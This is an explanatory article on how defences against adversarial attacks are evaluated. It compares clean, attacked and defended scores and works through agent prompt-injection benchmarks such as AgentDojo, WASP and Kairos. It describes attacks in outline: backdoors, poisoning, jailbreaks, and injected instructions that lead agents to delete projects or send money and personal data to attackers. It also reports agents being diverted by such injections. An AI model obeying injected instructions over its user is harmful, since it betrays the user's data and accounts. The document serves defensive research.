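# Clean, under-attack and defended settings in the evaluation of adversarial machine learning defences

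## What are the three settings, and what does each one measure?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A model learns a task from examples, and its developers normally test it on further examples of the same kind. An attacker crafts inputs, or tampers with the training data, so that the model fails in a way that serves the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes effective attacks at every phase of a system's life, from design and training to real-world use.

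Researchers usually show that a defence works by comparing three settings. The clean setting measures how well the undefended model performs on ordinary inputs. The attacked setting measures how much an attacker can reduce that model's performance. The defended setting adds the defence and measures how much of the lost performance it restores and what drawbacks it introduces.

### Attacks, defences and threat models

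Work on defences often deals with five kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. For instance, an intruder might send crafted traffic to a company's network monitor while it is still learning what normal activity looks like, so that a later intrusion looks normal too. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those that carry a particular small sticker.

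The other two kinds concern language models. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, to make the model act for the attacker. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a test suite for agents, which are language models that can call software tools. One of its injected instructions is to permanently delete a customer database. It separates direct injection, where the attacker's text goes into the user's prompt, from indirect injection, where the text is in a tool's response. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by asking for dangerous instructions written as a scene from a play. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is usually a victim of indirect prompt injection.

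A defence is any change to the model, its training or the software around it, intended to limit what attacks achieve. Some defences train the model on attacked inputs. Others clean up inputs before they reach the model, reject inputs that look suspicious, or restrict the tools an agent may call.

No defence stops every conceivable attacker, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker whom the defence should stop. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, they argue, a proposal is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Goals vary with the application: the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not at all about the reverse error. Powers need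 a limit too, since an attacker who may repaint a whole image can defeat any classifier. For images, researchers usually write that limit as

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D is a measure of distance between them and ε is the attacker's budget. Under one common choice of D, the ℓ∞ distance, the attacker may change every pixel but none of them by more than ε. As to knowledge, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers know this rule as Kerckhoffs' principle. It still lets the defender keep a small secret, such as a key, provided that the defender can easily replace it and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

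An attacker who knows the defence can adjust to it, so evaluators distinguish static attacks, which they fix in advance without regard to the defence under test, from adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against that defence. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient, which indicates how to change the input to raise the model's error. Some defences distort the gradient, and a static attack then fails even though as many harmful inputs exist as before. An adaptive attacker can find those inputs another way, for instance by querying the model and working from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

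### Three settings, four scores

The defended setting includes two different measurements, because an evaluator can run the defended model on ordinary inputs and under attack. A full comparison therefore has four measurements, with the undefended and defended models each tested on ordinary inputs and under attack.

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | C, the clean baseline | A, the attacked baseline |
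| Defended model | Dc, the defended clean score | Da, the defended attacked score |

All four scores must be on the same scale so that one can be subtracted from another. For an image classifier, the score is normally accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. For a language model or an agent, it is utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the system completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, reports utility separately for runs with and without an attack, for the bare agent and for the agent with each defence.

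Four quantities follow from the table. Attack damage is the performance the undefended model loses under attack, and defence benefit is the performance regained under attack by adding the defence. Clean cost is the performance lost by adding the defence when there is no attack. Recovery is defence benefit divided by attack damage.

Suppose an image classifier labels 95% of ordinary test images correctly (C) and 5% of attacked ones (A). With a defence, it would label 88% of ordinary images correctly (Dc) and 52% of attacked ones (Da).

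| Quantity | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack damage | C − A | 95 − 5 = 90 points |
| Defence benefit | Da − A | 52 − 5 = 47 points |
| Clean cost | C − Dc | 95 − 88 = 7 points |
| Recovery | (Da − A) / (C − A) | 47 / 90 = 52% |

Recovery and Da are both 52% by coincidence. Under attack, the defended model still falls 43 points short of the clean baseline. Seven of those points are performance that the defence loses on clean inputs, and the owner has this loss whether or not anyone attacks. The other 36 are the difference between Dc and Da, which is the loss the attack still causes in the defended model.

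The accuracy that the defence loses on clean inputs also limits recovery in practice. If the attack had no effect on the defended model, Da would equal Dc at 88%, and recovery would be 83/90, or about 92%. If the attack does no damage to the undefended model, C equals A and the formula divides by zero. When C and A are close, a difference of a point or two can change the result greatly.

The two columns of the table are not equally easy to fill. To estimate C or Dc, an evaluator takes a sample of ordinary inputs and computes an average; a few hundred or a few thousand inputs are often enough. Under attack, the quantity of interest is a worst case:

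robust accuracy = the share of test inputs for which the model gives the right answer on every x′ that the threat model permits

An input counts as a failure if even one permitted alteration succeeds. Evaluators can rarely try every permitted x′, so they run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. If the attack misses a harmful x′, the input is wrongly counted as safe. The measured A and Da are therefore upper bounds on the true worst-case scores, apart from sampling error, and a stronger attack can only lower them. A gap between A and Da may reflect a good defence or an attack better suited to the undefended model than to the defended one.

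Results from agents are less tidy than the invented example. *Kairos* (2026) presents a defence that enforces security rules at the boundary between an agent and the system it acts on. Without the defence, the agent completed 82.7% of user tasks when there was no attack and 59.8% under attack. With the defence, it completed 85.1% and 69.5%. Attack damage is thus 22.9 points, defence benefit 9.7 points and recovery about 42%. The clean cost is −2.4 points, but the paper describes the two clean scores as matching rather than claiming an improvement, which seems sensible for so small a difference.

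*Kairos* also gives the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal; the attempts it counts are all the cases with an injection. That rate fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. So the defence stopped nearly all of the injections that had worked before, and yet less than half of the lost task performance came back. There is no contradiction here. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's as well, or it can fail at both, so a blocked attack does not guarantee a finished task. For this reason the attack success rate needs a place of its own beside the four task scores. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the reduction as

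ΔASR = ASR₀ − ASR_d

where ASR₀ is the attack success rate before the defence and ASR_d the rate after it. For *Kairos* the difference is 44.3 points. The survey asks evaluators to measure any loss on benign tasks jointly with it.

A second case shows that a percentage may be based on very few tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes the scores of several defences from the published logs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out user tasks while attackers inject instructions. One defence, a tool filter, uses a language model to pick out the relevant tools before the agent starts work. Without an attack, utility was 67.1% for the undefended agent and 69.7% with the filter. Under attack, it was 51.0% and 56.1%, so the filter recovered about 32% of the utility that the undefended agent lost. There were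 only 76 test tasks, so the 2.6-point gap between the clean scores amounts to two tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the undefended clean score alone runs from 56.6% to 77.6%.

### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers were already attacking spam filters and intrusion detectors in the 2000s, mostly with procedures devised for a single application. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) developed a general method in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in April 2014. They pointed out that ordinary testing assumes the data a model meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designer collected, and that an adversary who reacts to the model breaks this assumption. They therefore asked designers to simulate attacks before deployment, which they called a what-if analysis, and to begin by writing down the adversary's goal,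 knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues list the same three elements in their account of a threat model.

Their experiment on spam shows what the second measurement adds to the first. They trained two types of classifier, each with four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested the eight resulting filters on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew the weight that the filter attached to every word and could insert or disguise up to a set number of words in each message. The spammer's best strategy is to go through the words in order of weight, adding those that make a message look legitimate and disguising those that give it away. The researchers raised the limit on changed words step by step from zero. They scored each filter on how much spam it caught while wrongly blocking at most a tenth of legitimate mail.

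At a budget of zero, which is the ordinary test, the eight filters scored much the same, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, a logistic regression model with 20,000 words clearly beat the other filters at every budget, though all eight had fallen to zero by the time the spammer could change 30 to 50 words.

In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues examined a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face. In one plausible configuration, it wrongly accepted impostors in 0.1% of attempts. The rate rose to 10% when the impostor had a perfect copy of the face, and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The researchers concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the result counts against the common belief that an attacker must forge every trait to get past such a system.

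Their third experiment comes close to testing a defence. It used a network intrusion detector with a parameter that controlled how tightly the detector fitted its training samples. The tighter fit scored slightly better when nobody attacked, but it fell behind the looser one once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data. The looser fit's performance barely dropped until that share passed 30%. Biggio and colleagues recommended the looser fit despite its small loss of clean performance, and left the general design of secure classifiers as a separate open problem. Their method therefore mostly fills the top row of the table, C and A, for each candidate model.

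By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences for image classifiers, and others had broken most of them soon after publication. Carlini and colleagues responded with a checklist of evaluation errors, sorted roughly by how widespread and serious each one is. They list failure to report clean accuracy among the "common severe flaws", which can completely invalidate a claim of robustness. Their concern is that a defence may degrade performance on the original task, so in the terms used here, meeting this item means reporting Dc and comparing it with C.

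They treat A quite differently. They list attacking a similar but undefended model among the special cases, as part of a study in which the evaluator removes the components of the defence and checks that the attack then succeeds. This tests the attack, because if a model without its defence still appears robust, the evaluator is probably running the attack incorrectly. The checklist includes other tests of the attack and counts omitting them as severe. For example, an evaluator should enlarge the attacker's budget until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. An evaluation can therefore satisfy the most serious items on the list without measuring A, which is needed to calculate attack damage, defence benefit and recovery.

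That does not make the checklist wrong, because Carlini and colleagues never offered it as a definition of a complete evaluation. They warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could probably pass all of them, while some of the strongest defences known at the time did not, including a method by Aleksander Mądry, one of the checklist's authors. They included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the error. They called the list a living document, dated that version 18 February 2019, and expected the common errors to change in later years.

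### The same scores under different labels

The three settings have no standard collective name. The row labels "w/o attack", "w/o defense" and "w/ defense" in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, almost literally describe them. However, the first label refers to a model trained on clean data and the other two to a model trained on poisoned data, a complication that arises only with attacks on training.

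Labels for the individual scores vary more, and the same label can refer to different scores. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to testing image models against attacks, uses "clean" or "benign" performance for a model's score before any attack, which for an undefended model is C. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), "clean accuracy" means the defended model's score, Dc, and C is called "original accuracy". A reader who took "clean accuracy" in that paper to mean C would compare Dc with itself and wrongly conclude that the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

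| Source | C | A | Dc | Da |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* | original accuracy | (no separate label) | natural or clean accuracy | adversarial or robust accuracy |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | clean utility | utility under attack | clean utility | utility under attack |
| *Kairos* | benign utility | utility under attack | benign utility | utility under attack |

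In the two agent papers, the label gives only the column of the two-by-two table, and the name of the defence gives the row. Research on backdoors often pairs a clean score with an attack success rate instead of a task score under attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this and calls the clean score "benign accuracy". Zhang and colleagues use "performance under no attack" for C, but "benign performance" for a backdoored agent's score on queries without the trigger.

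The MEFA paper uses "robust" and "adversarial" as synonyms, but the HEART library's guide defines robust accuracy over all test samples and adversarial accuracy over only those the model classified correctly before the attack. In the invented example, the undefended model gets 95 of every 100 images right without an attack and 5 right under attack, so its robust accuracy is 5%. If those 5 are among the original 95, its adversarial accuracy is 5/95, or about 5.3%. The gap is small because the model made few errors before the attack. A model that got 60 of 100 images right before the attack and kept 30 of those right under it would have a robust accuracy of 30% and an adversarial accuracy of 50%.

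## What does a result hide when the clean baseline is missing?

Suppose the invented image classifier's results omit C, the undefended model's score on ordinary images. The undefended model still scores 5% under attack, and the defended model scores 52% under attack and 88% on ordinary images. The defence benefit is still 47 points, but a reader can no longer tell how much the defence lowers the score on ordinary images. The drop is 7 points if C is 95% and zero if C is 88%, and the three remaining numbers fit both cases equally well.

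Without C, a reader also can't calculate attack damage or recovery. If C is 88% instead of 95%, the attack caused a loss of 83 points rather than 90, and the defence recovered 57% of that loss rather than 52%. A reader can often guess C fairly closely for a standard image dataset from other published models, but clean scores vary much more among agents. In the AgentDojo tests in *Kairos*, undefended agents completed between 29.8% and 87.0% of the same user tasks with no attack present, depending on the language model.

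### Hard tasks that look like attack damage

An agent that fails at a task under attack might have failed without the attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that separate the failures the attack caused from the rest. The benchmark tests agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for a particular type of work. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in the skill or the files around it, for example in a doctored helper script or a false record in the agent's memory. Jin and colleagues derived 155 such cases from 47 ordinary tasks. Each case has its own program that checks what the agent leaves behind for traces of the unsafe behaviour.

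Jin and colleagues ran Codex, a command-line coding agent, with the model GPT-5.4 on a subset of 60 cases. Under attack, it fully completed 19 of the 60 tasks, or 31.7%. On the original tasks with clean skills, its success rate was 50.0%, so attack damage is 18.3 points. The agent failed 41 tasks under attack and would have failed 30 at its clean rate, so the attack accounts for a net 11 of the 41 failures, or about 27%. On these figures, most of the failures under attack were due to the difficulty of the tasks, but a reader who saw only the 31.7% might attribute them all to the attack.

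The estimate is imprecise. The 60 cases come from 47 distinct tasks, and the researchers ran each clean task once, then counted 13 of the results twice to match the mix of attacked cases. This makes the two averages comparable, but the clean average still rests on only 47 runs. Agents' results also vary between runs. In the researchers' defence experiments, the same undefended agent completed 20 of the 60 attacked cases rather than 19. A rough calculation that treats all runs as independent gives a 95% interval for attack damage from about zero to 37 points. At the top of that range, the attack would account for slightly more than half of the failures. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both settings use the same tasks.

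Jin and colleagues ran this clean comparison for only one of their nine pairings of agent and model. Over all 155 cases, task success under attack ranged from 17.4% for Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 to 42.6% for Codex with GPT-5.5. MiniMax-M2.7 may have lost more to the attacks, or it may have been worse at the tasks to begin with. Measuring how much each explanation contributes to the gap would require a clean run for every pairing.

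### Weak agents that look safe

An agent may lack the skill to carry out an attacker's instructions, just as it may fail at any other task. Its attack success rate will then be low even though it did not resist the attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for web-browsing agents that can reveal this problem. It uses hosted copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a discussion forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker has only the powers of an ordinary member of those sites, such as opening an issue or writing a post. The user asks for something easy, like a comment or an upvote, while the attacker's text tells the agent to do something harmful, such as delete the user's project or change the email address on the account. There are 21 attacker goals, each with two user tasks and two forms of injection, which makes 84 cases.

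Evtimov and colleagues score each attack in two ways. A language model reads the agent's log and decides whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task at any point. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The agents they tested, all from early 2025 or before, began to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. They call this "security through incompetence" in the preprint and "security by incompetence" in the NeurIPS version.

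| Agent in WASP | Diverted | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI o1, with the same kind of training | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both have a perfect score for attack success rate, yet the attacks diverted GPT-4o in 14 of 84 cases and GPT-4o-mini in 45. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 25 of the user's 84 tasks. Evtimov and colleagues give no clean score for that configuration, so it is unclear whether the attacks threw the agent off course or it handled its tools badly all along. In a different software framework, without that form of protection, the same model completed 75.0% of user tasks under attack. This suggests, but does not prove, that the set-up was part of the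 problem.

The researchers also checked GPT-4o's actions by hand in one configuration. In nearly half of the cases, the agent's first step after it met the injection served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often got lost, clicking on irrelevant parts of the page even while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. Protection that depends on such failures would disappear as agents improved, and the figures for o1, the most successful of these agents on ordinary web tasks, are in line with that. However, o1 ran in a different framework from GPT-4o, so the difference between them may not be due to capability alone. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025, so the low completion rates need to be measured again before anyone relies on them.

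Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This didn't surprise them, because a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked. One of their attacks told an AI travel agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often completed one of the two tasks but not both.

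A clean baseline helps distinguish agents that resist attacks from agents too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 4.24% on AgentDojo's easiest tasks for the small model Llama 3.1 8B before further training. The model completed 24.85% of user tasks under attack, but the table gives no clean score for comparison. The low attack success rate could mean that the model resisted the injections, or that it was too weak to complete most tasks, whether the user's or the attacker's. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an attack success rate below 10% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model, with no defence and a fixed attack. Its clean utility was 89.5%, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation unless the attacker's tasks were far harder than the user's.

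That condition matters because C measures skill at the user's tasks, not the attacker's. In the *Kairos* tests, Llama-3.3-70B completed 29.8% of user tasks without an attack but carried out the attacker's task in 32.3% of attacked cases. So an agent that is of little use to its owner can still be dangerous. A more direct way to check whether an agent can do the attacker's task is to give it that task as an ordinary request.

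Another remedy is to measure whether an attack diverts the agent from the user's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack on WASP as successful once it does so, even if the agent never reaches the attacker's goal. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports diversion and completion of the attacker's goal separately.

Technical limits can create the same false impression. In the AgentDojo tests in *Heads of Security* (2026), a run that exceeds 12,288 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) stops and counts as a failure for both the user's task and the attacker's. Exceeding the limit therefore improves an agent's security score. The paper excludes AgentDojo tasks that can exceed the limit on the base model, which should remove much of the problem there, but it excludes none from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with more open-ended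 tasks.

### Fewer successful attacks, but unfinished work

AgentDojo simulates four settings for an agent: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal from the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. The injected text appears in what the agent's tools return. Programs check the outcome by inspecting the final state of the simulated accounts and files. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

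| AgentDojo measure | What it counts | Score in the two-by-two table |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | user tasks that the agent solves with no attack | C or Dc |
| Utility under attack | security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects | A or Da |
| Targeted attack success rate | security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | none |

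*Kairos* shows how far the last two measures can diverge. Its monitor lets an agent's action through if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source, and holds doubtful actions until a second language model approves or refuses them. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on AgentDojo, the monitor stopped about 94% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but recovered only about 42% of the lost utility. Utility under attack rose from 59.8% to 69.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for a return to normal without the clean baseline of 82.7%.

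The paper suggests why task completion partly recovers under the defence. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, but when the monitor refuses an action, it notifies the agent and instructs it to continue with the rest of the request. Some agents evidently still fail to continue.

The same table in *Kairos* covers five other defences. The PI detector is a classifier that looks for injected instructions in tool outputs. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool output, and spotlighting marks outside content as data. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task, and CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The recovery column is calculated from the published scores.

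| Defence (GPT-4.1, AgentDojo) | Attack success | Utility under attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 54.2% | −24% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6% | 63.7% | 17% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 57.6% | −10% |
| PI detector | 9.5% | 24.0% | −156% |
| *Kairos* | 2.7% | 69.5% | 42% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 40.7% | −83% |

CaMeL has the lowest attack success rate, but under attack its agent completes far fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. Prompt sandwiching hardly reduces attack success, yet it restores a sixth of the lost utility. The evaluators ran each configuration only once, so a small difference such as Progent's loss of 2.2 points is weak evidence. The losses for CaMeL and the PI detector are too large to be explained by variation between runs.

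The contrast is sharper on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 injection cases in which the agent has to work out its next steps as it goes along. With GPT-4o as the agent, the PI detector completed 0.6% of user tasks under attack and Progent 5.8%, according to figures that *Kairos* takes from AgentDyn's publication. Their attack success rates of 0.9% and 1.7% would look excellent in isolation. The clean baseline of 53.3% shows that the tasks were not simply too hard for the agent.

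The *Kairos* monitor also reached 1.7% attack success on AgentDyn, and its agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack. That is far more than with Progent, but the undefended agent completed 55.5%, so the defence benefit is −18.4 points. The paper attributes the loss to held actions that later steps depend on. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they had to continue past one held action and 62% when they had to continue past two or more.

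Recovery is useless in this case because the undefended agent scored slightly higher under attack than without one, which makes attack damage −2.2 points. Dividing −18.4 by −2.2 gives a recovery of more than 800% for a defence that lowered the score. When C and A are this close, an evaluator should report the differences and leave the ratio out.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 60 cases. When they gave Codex with GPT-5.4 additional safety guidance about which files to trust, attack success fell from 25 cases to 18. Full task completion also fell, from 20 cases to 15, which was even further below the 30 completed in the clean runs.

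### Rival definitions of utility under attack

Debenedetti and colleagues count a case towards utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Several later papers define the measure without this condition. *Kairos* and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) count the user tasks that the agent completes when injected content is present, and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* also requires only that the agent complete the user's task.

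The condition can decide whether a defence appears to help. Suppose an undefended agent faces 100 attacked cases with these results:

| Invented example | Attacker's task done | Attacker's task not done |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done | 30 | 40 |
| User's task not done | 15 | 15 |

Attack success is 45%. Utility under attack is 70% if every completed user task counts, and 40% if the attacker must also have failed. A defence that blocked every attacker action and changed nothing else would have zero benefit under the looser definition, where utility stays at 70%, but a benefit of 30 points under the stricter one, where it rises from 40% to 70%. The stricter definition already counts some successful attacks as lost utility, so a paper that reports it alongside attack success partly counts the same improvement twice.

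A reader can sometimes infer from the results which definition the evaluators used. If achieving the attacker's goal counts as an adversarial side effect, no case can count towards both measures, so their sum cannot exceed 100%. For the undefended GPT-4.1 agent in *Kairos*, the sum is 59.8 + 47.0 = 106.8%, so the agent must have served both the user and the attacker in at least 6.8% of cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 68.75% for both measures on Agent Security Bench with GPT-4o, which means an overlap of at least 37.5%. A sum below 100% does not show which definition was used, because cases in which the agent did neither task may offset the overlap.

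Evaluations also differ in their test cases and baselines. *Kairos* uses AgentDojo's original 629 security cases, while *Meta-SecAlign* and Bhagwatkar and colleagues use 949. *Meta-SecAlign* also applies prompt sandwiching in all its AgentDojo tests, including those of the model it starts from, so its baseline agent already has one defence. This baseline is fair for measuring what *Meta-SecAlign*'s training adds, but it does not give C for an agent with no defence. In the *Kairos* tests, sandwiching alone raised GPT-4.1's clean utility from 82.7% to 87.6%.

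The choice of user task can also make the utility score meaningless. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that a WASP agent can post the requested comment without reading the issue that contains the injection. A defence could therefore hide the whole issue from the agent without lowering utility. The paper replaces the task with one in which the right comment depends on whether the issue mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read the text containing the attack.

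### Why a score under attack can exceed the clean score

Published tables contain many results in which an agent does better under attack than without one, which an attack should not cause. The most extreme come from the WASP preprint. GPT-4o-mini completed 11% of tasks without an attack and 75% under attack, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 completed 2% and 56%. Evtimov and colleagues explain that the two scores come from different tasks. The clean scores come from WebArena, an older benchmark that often requires long sequences of actions, while the user tasks in the attacked runs are deliberately easy. The clean scores are a reasonable indication of general ability, but subtracting the under-attack score from the clean score would give GPT-4o-mini an attack damage of −64 points.

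AgentDojo uses the same user tasks in the clean and under-attack settings but weights them differently. Benign utility counts each task once, while utility under attack counts it once for every attacker goal in its environment, and the number of goals varies between environments.

| AgentDojo setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases | Share of clean average | Share of attacked average |
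|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 41.2% | 38.2% |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 20.6% | 22.3% |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 16.5% | 22.9% |

If an agent completes 90% of banking tasks, 50% of Slack tasks and 70% of the rest, and attacks have no effect on it, its benign utility is 69.0% and its utility under attack is 71.2%. The 2.2-point gain comes entirely from banking's greater weight in the attacked score. An evaluator can avoid this by weighting the clean results the same way as the attacked ones, as Jin and colleagues did.

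Chance accounts for much of the remaining apparent gain under attack. The undefended agent's rise on AgentDyn, from 53.3% to 55.5%, is equivalent to little more than one of the 60 clean tasks. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 scores 38.0% clean and 40.7% under attack on AgentDojo, a difference equivalent to fewer than three tasks out of 97. For CaMeL with GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 53.60% clean and 54.50% under attack, a difference well within the 9.9-point margin on the clean figure.

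A defended agent could conceivably show a real improvement. When the *Kairos* monitor refuses an action, it sends the agent a notice reminding it of the user's request, and this happens more often under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that several defences raised benign utility because they put extra emphasis on the original instructions. To show such an effect, an evaluator would need repeated runs on the same tasks with the same weights.

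### When attack success may be enough

A security team might reply that finishing the user's work is not its job. If an agent fails to pay a bill, the user can pay it by hand, but stolen money may never come back. The way researchers set up their tests gives this reply some support. Debenedetti and colleagues interpret utility under attack as a measure of robustness to denial of service, meaning attacks that aim only to stop the agent from working. The threat model in *Kairos* explicitly excludes availability. For an attacker who wants to steal data or take unauthorised actions, the fall from 47.0% to 2.7% is the result that matters, and a recovery of 42% does not count against it.

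An evaluator can reasonably judge a defence by attack success alone when the threat model excludes denial of service and the same agent is tested with and without the defence. The undefended rate must also be high enough to show that the agent can do what the attacker asks. GPT-4.1 meets this last requirement at 47.0%, but the GPT-4o-mini configuration in WASP does not, because its rate is already zero. Comparing different agents requires more evidence, because the one with the lower rate may just be less capable.

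The team also has to rule out a defence that works by stopping the agent altogether. Evtimov and colleagues included a utility score in WASP because an agent that ignores the user and halts at once would be perfectly secure. Some benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which feeds agents fixed tool outputs, do not measure utility. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a detector reduced attacks on InjecAgent, they therefore could not determine whether the agent still did its work. They suspected a loss because the same type of detector had roughly halved clean utility on AgentDojo, from 83.02% to 41.49%. In *AutoDojo*, another detector cut the fixed attack's success against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but clean utility fell by 35.1 points from a baseline of 89.5%. A team that guards a payment system might accept that loss to stop an attack that had succeeded less than 10% of the time, but it could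 not judge the trade-off without the baseline.

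## What does a result hide when the undefended model is not attacked?

Suppose the invented image classifier's results omit A, the undefended model's score under attack. They still show that the undefended model scores 95% on clean inputs (C), and that the defended model scores 88% on clean inputs (Dc) and 52% under attack (Da). A reader can see that the defence lowers the clean score by 7 points, but can't tell how much, if at all, it raises the score under attack.

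| If A were | Attack damage | Defence benefit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 points | 47 points | 52% |
| 50% | 45 points | 2 points | 4% |
| 60% | 35 points | −8 points | −23% |

If A were 50%, the attack would be weak, and the undefended model would be nearly as accurate under attack as the defended model, at 52%. The owner would lose 7 points on ordinary images to gain 2 under attack. If A were 60%, the defence would lower accuracy whether or not anyone attacked.

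### The attacked baseline as a positive control

Attacking the undefended model shows whether the attack works. If the attack fails there, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. The attack on the undefended model is a positive control, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory tests alongside its other samples. If the known sample comes back negative, the test is faulty and the other negative results can't be trusted.

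Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give a recent example from AgentDojo. They sort prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the injected text and whether the attacker spreads it over several documents. They found that nine existing benchmarks, taken together, left 19 of the 144 possible pairings of these properties untested. To see whether such gaps matter, they took all 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office setting and drew one attacker goal at random for each. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injection had three properties at once:

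- It applied only under a stated condition, such as the user asking to pay a particular invoice.
- It concerned the same topic as the user's request.
- It changed the content of the agent's work, such as an address in an email, without changing which tools the agent used.

The researchers ran the 40 original and 40 rewritten cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, first with no added defence and then with each of four defences. Two look for injections in what the agent reads. One is a small classifier based on DeBERTa, and the other, PromptArmor, has a language model find and delete the injections. MELON reruns the agent without the user's task and blocks tool calls that also appear in the rerun, since those probably come from an injection. The fourth was CaMeL, the fixed-plan defence from the *Kairos* tests. The researchers also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a separate model that its developers trained to resist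 injections.

| Configuration | Attack success, original cases | Attack success, rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no added defence | 0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| with MELON | 0% | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| with the DeBERTa detector | 0% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| with PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| with CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) |

On the original cases, the undefended agent stopped every attack and completed all 40 user tasks, so the defences had nothing to improve. A developer could still have truthfully advertised any of the four defences as stopping every attack. On the rewritten cases, the defences differed in how many attacks they let through, and differed further in how many user tasks the agent completed. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor each let through three attacks, but the agent completed 40% of user tasks with the detector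 and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL let through the fewest attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with it.

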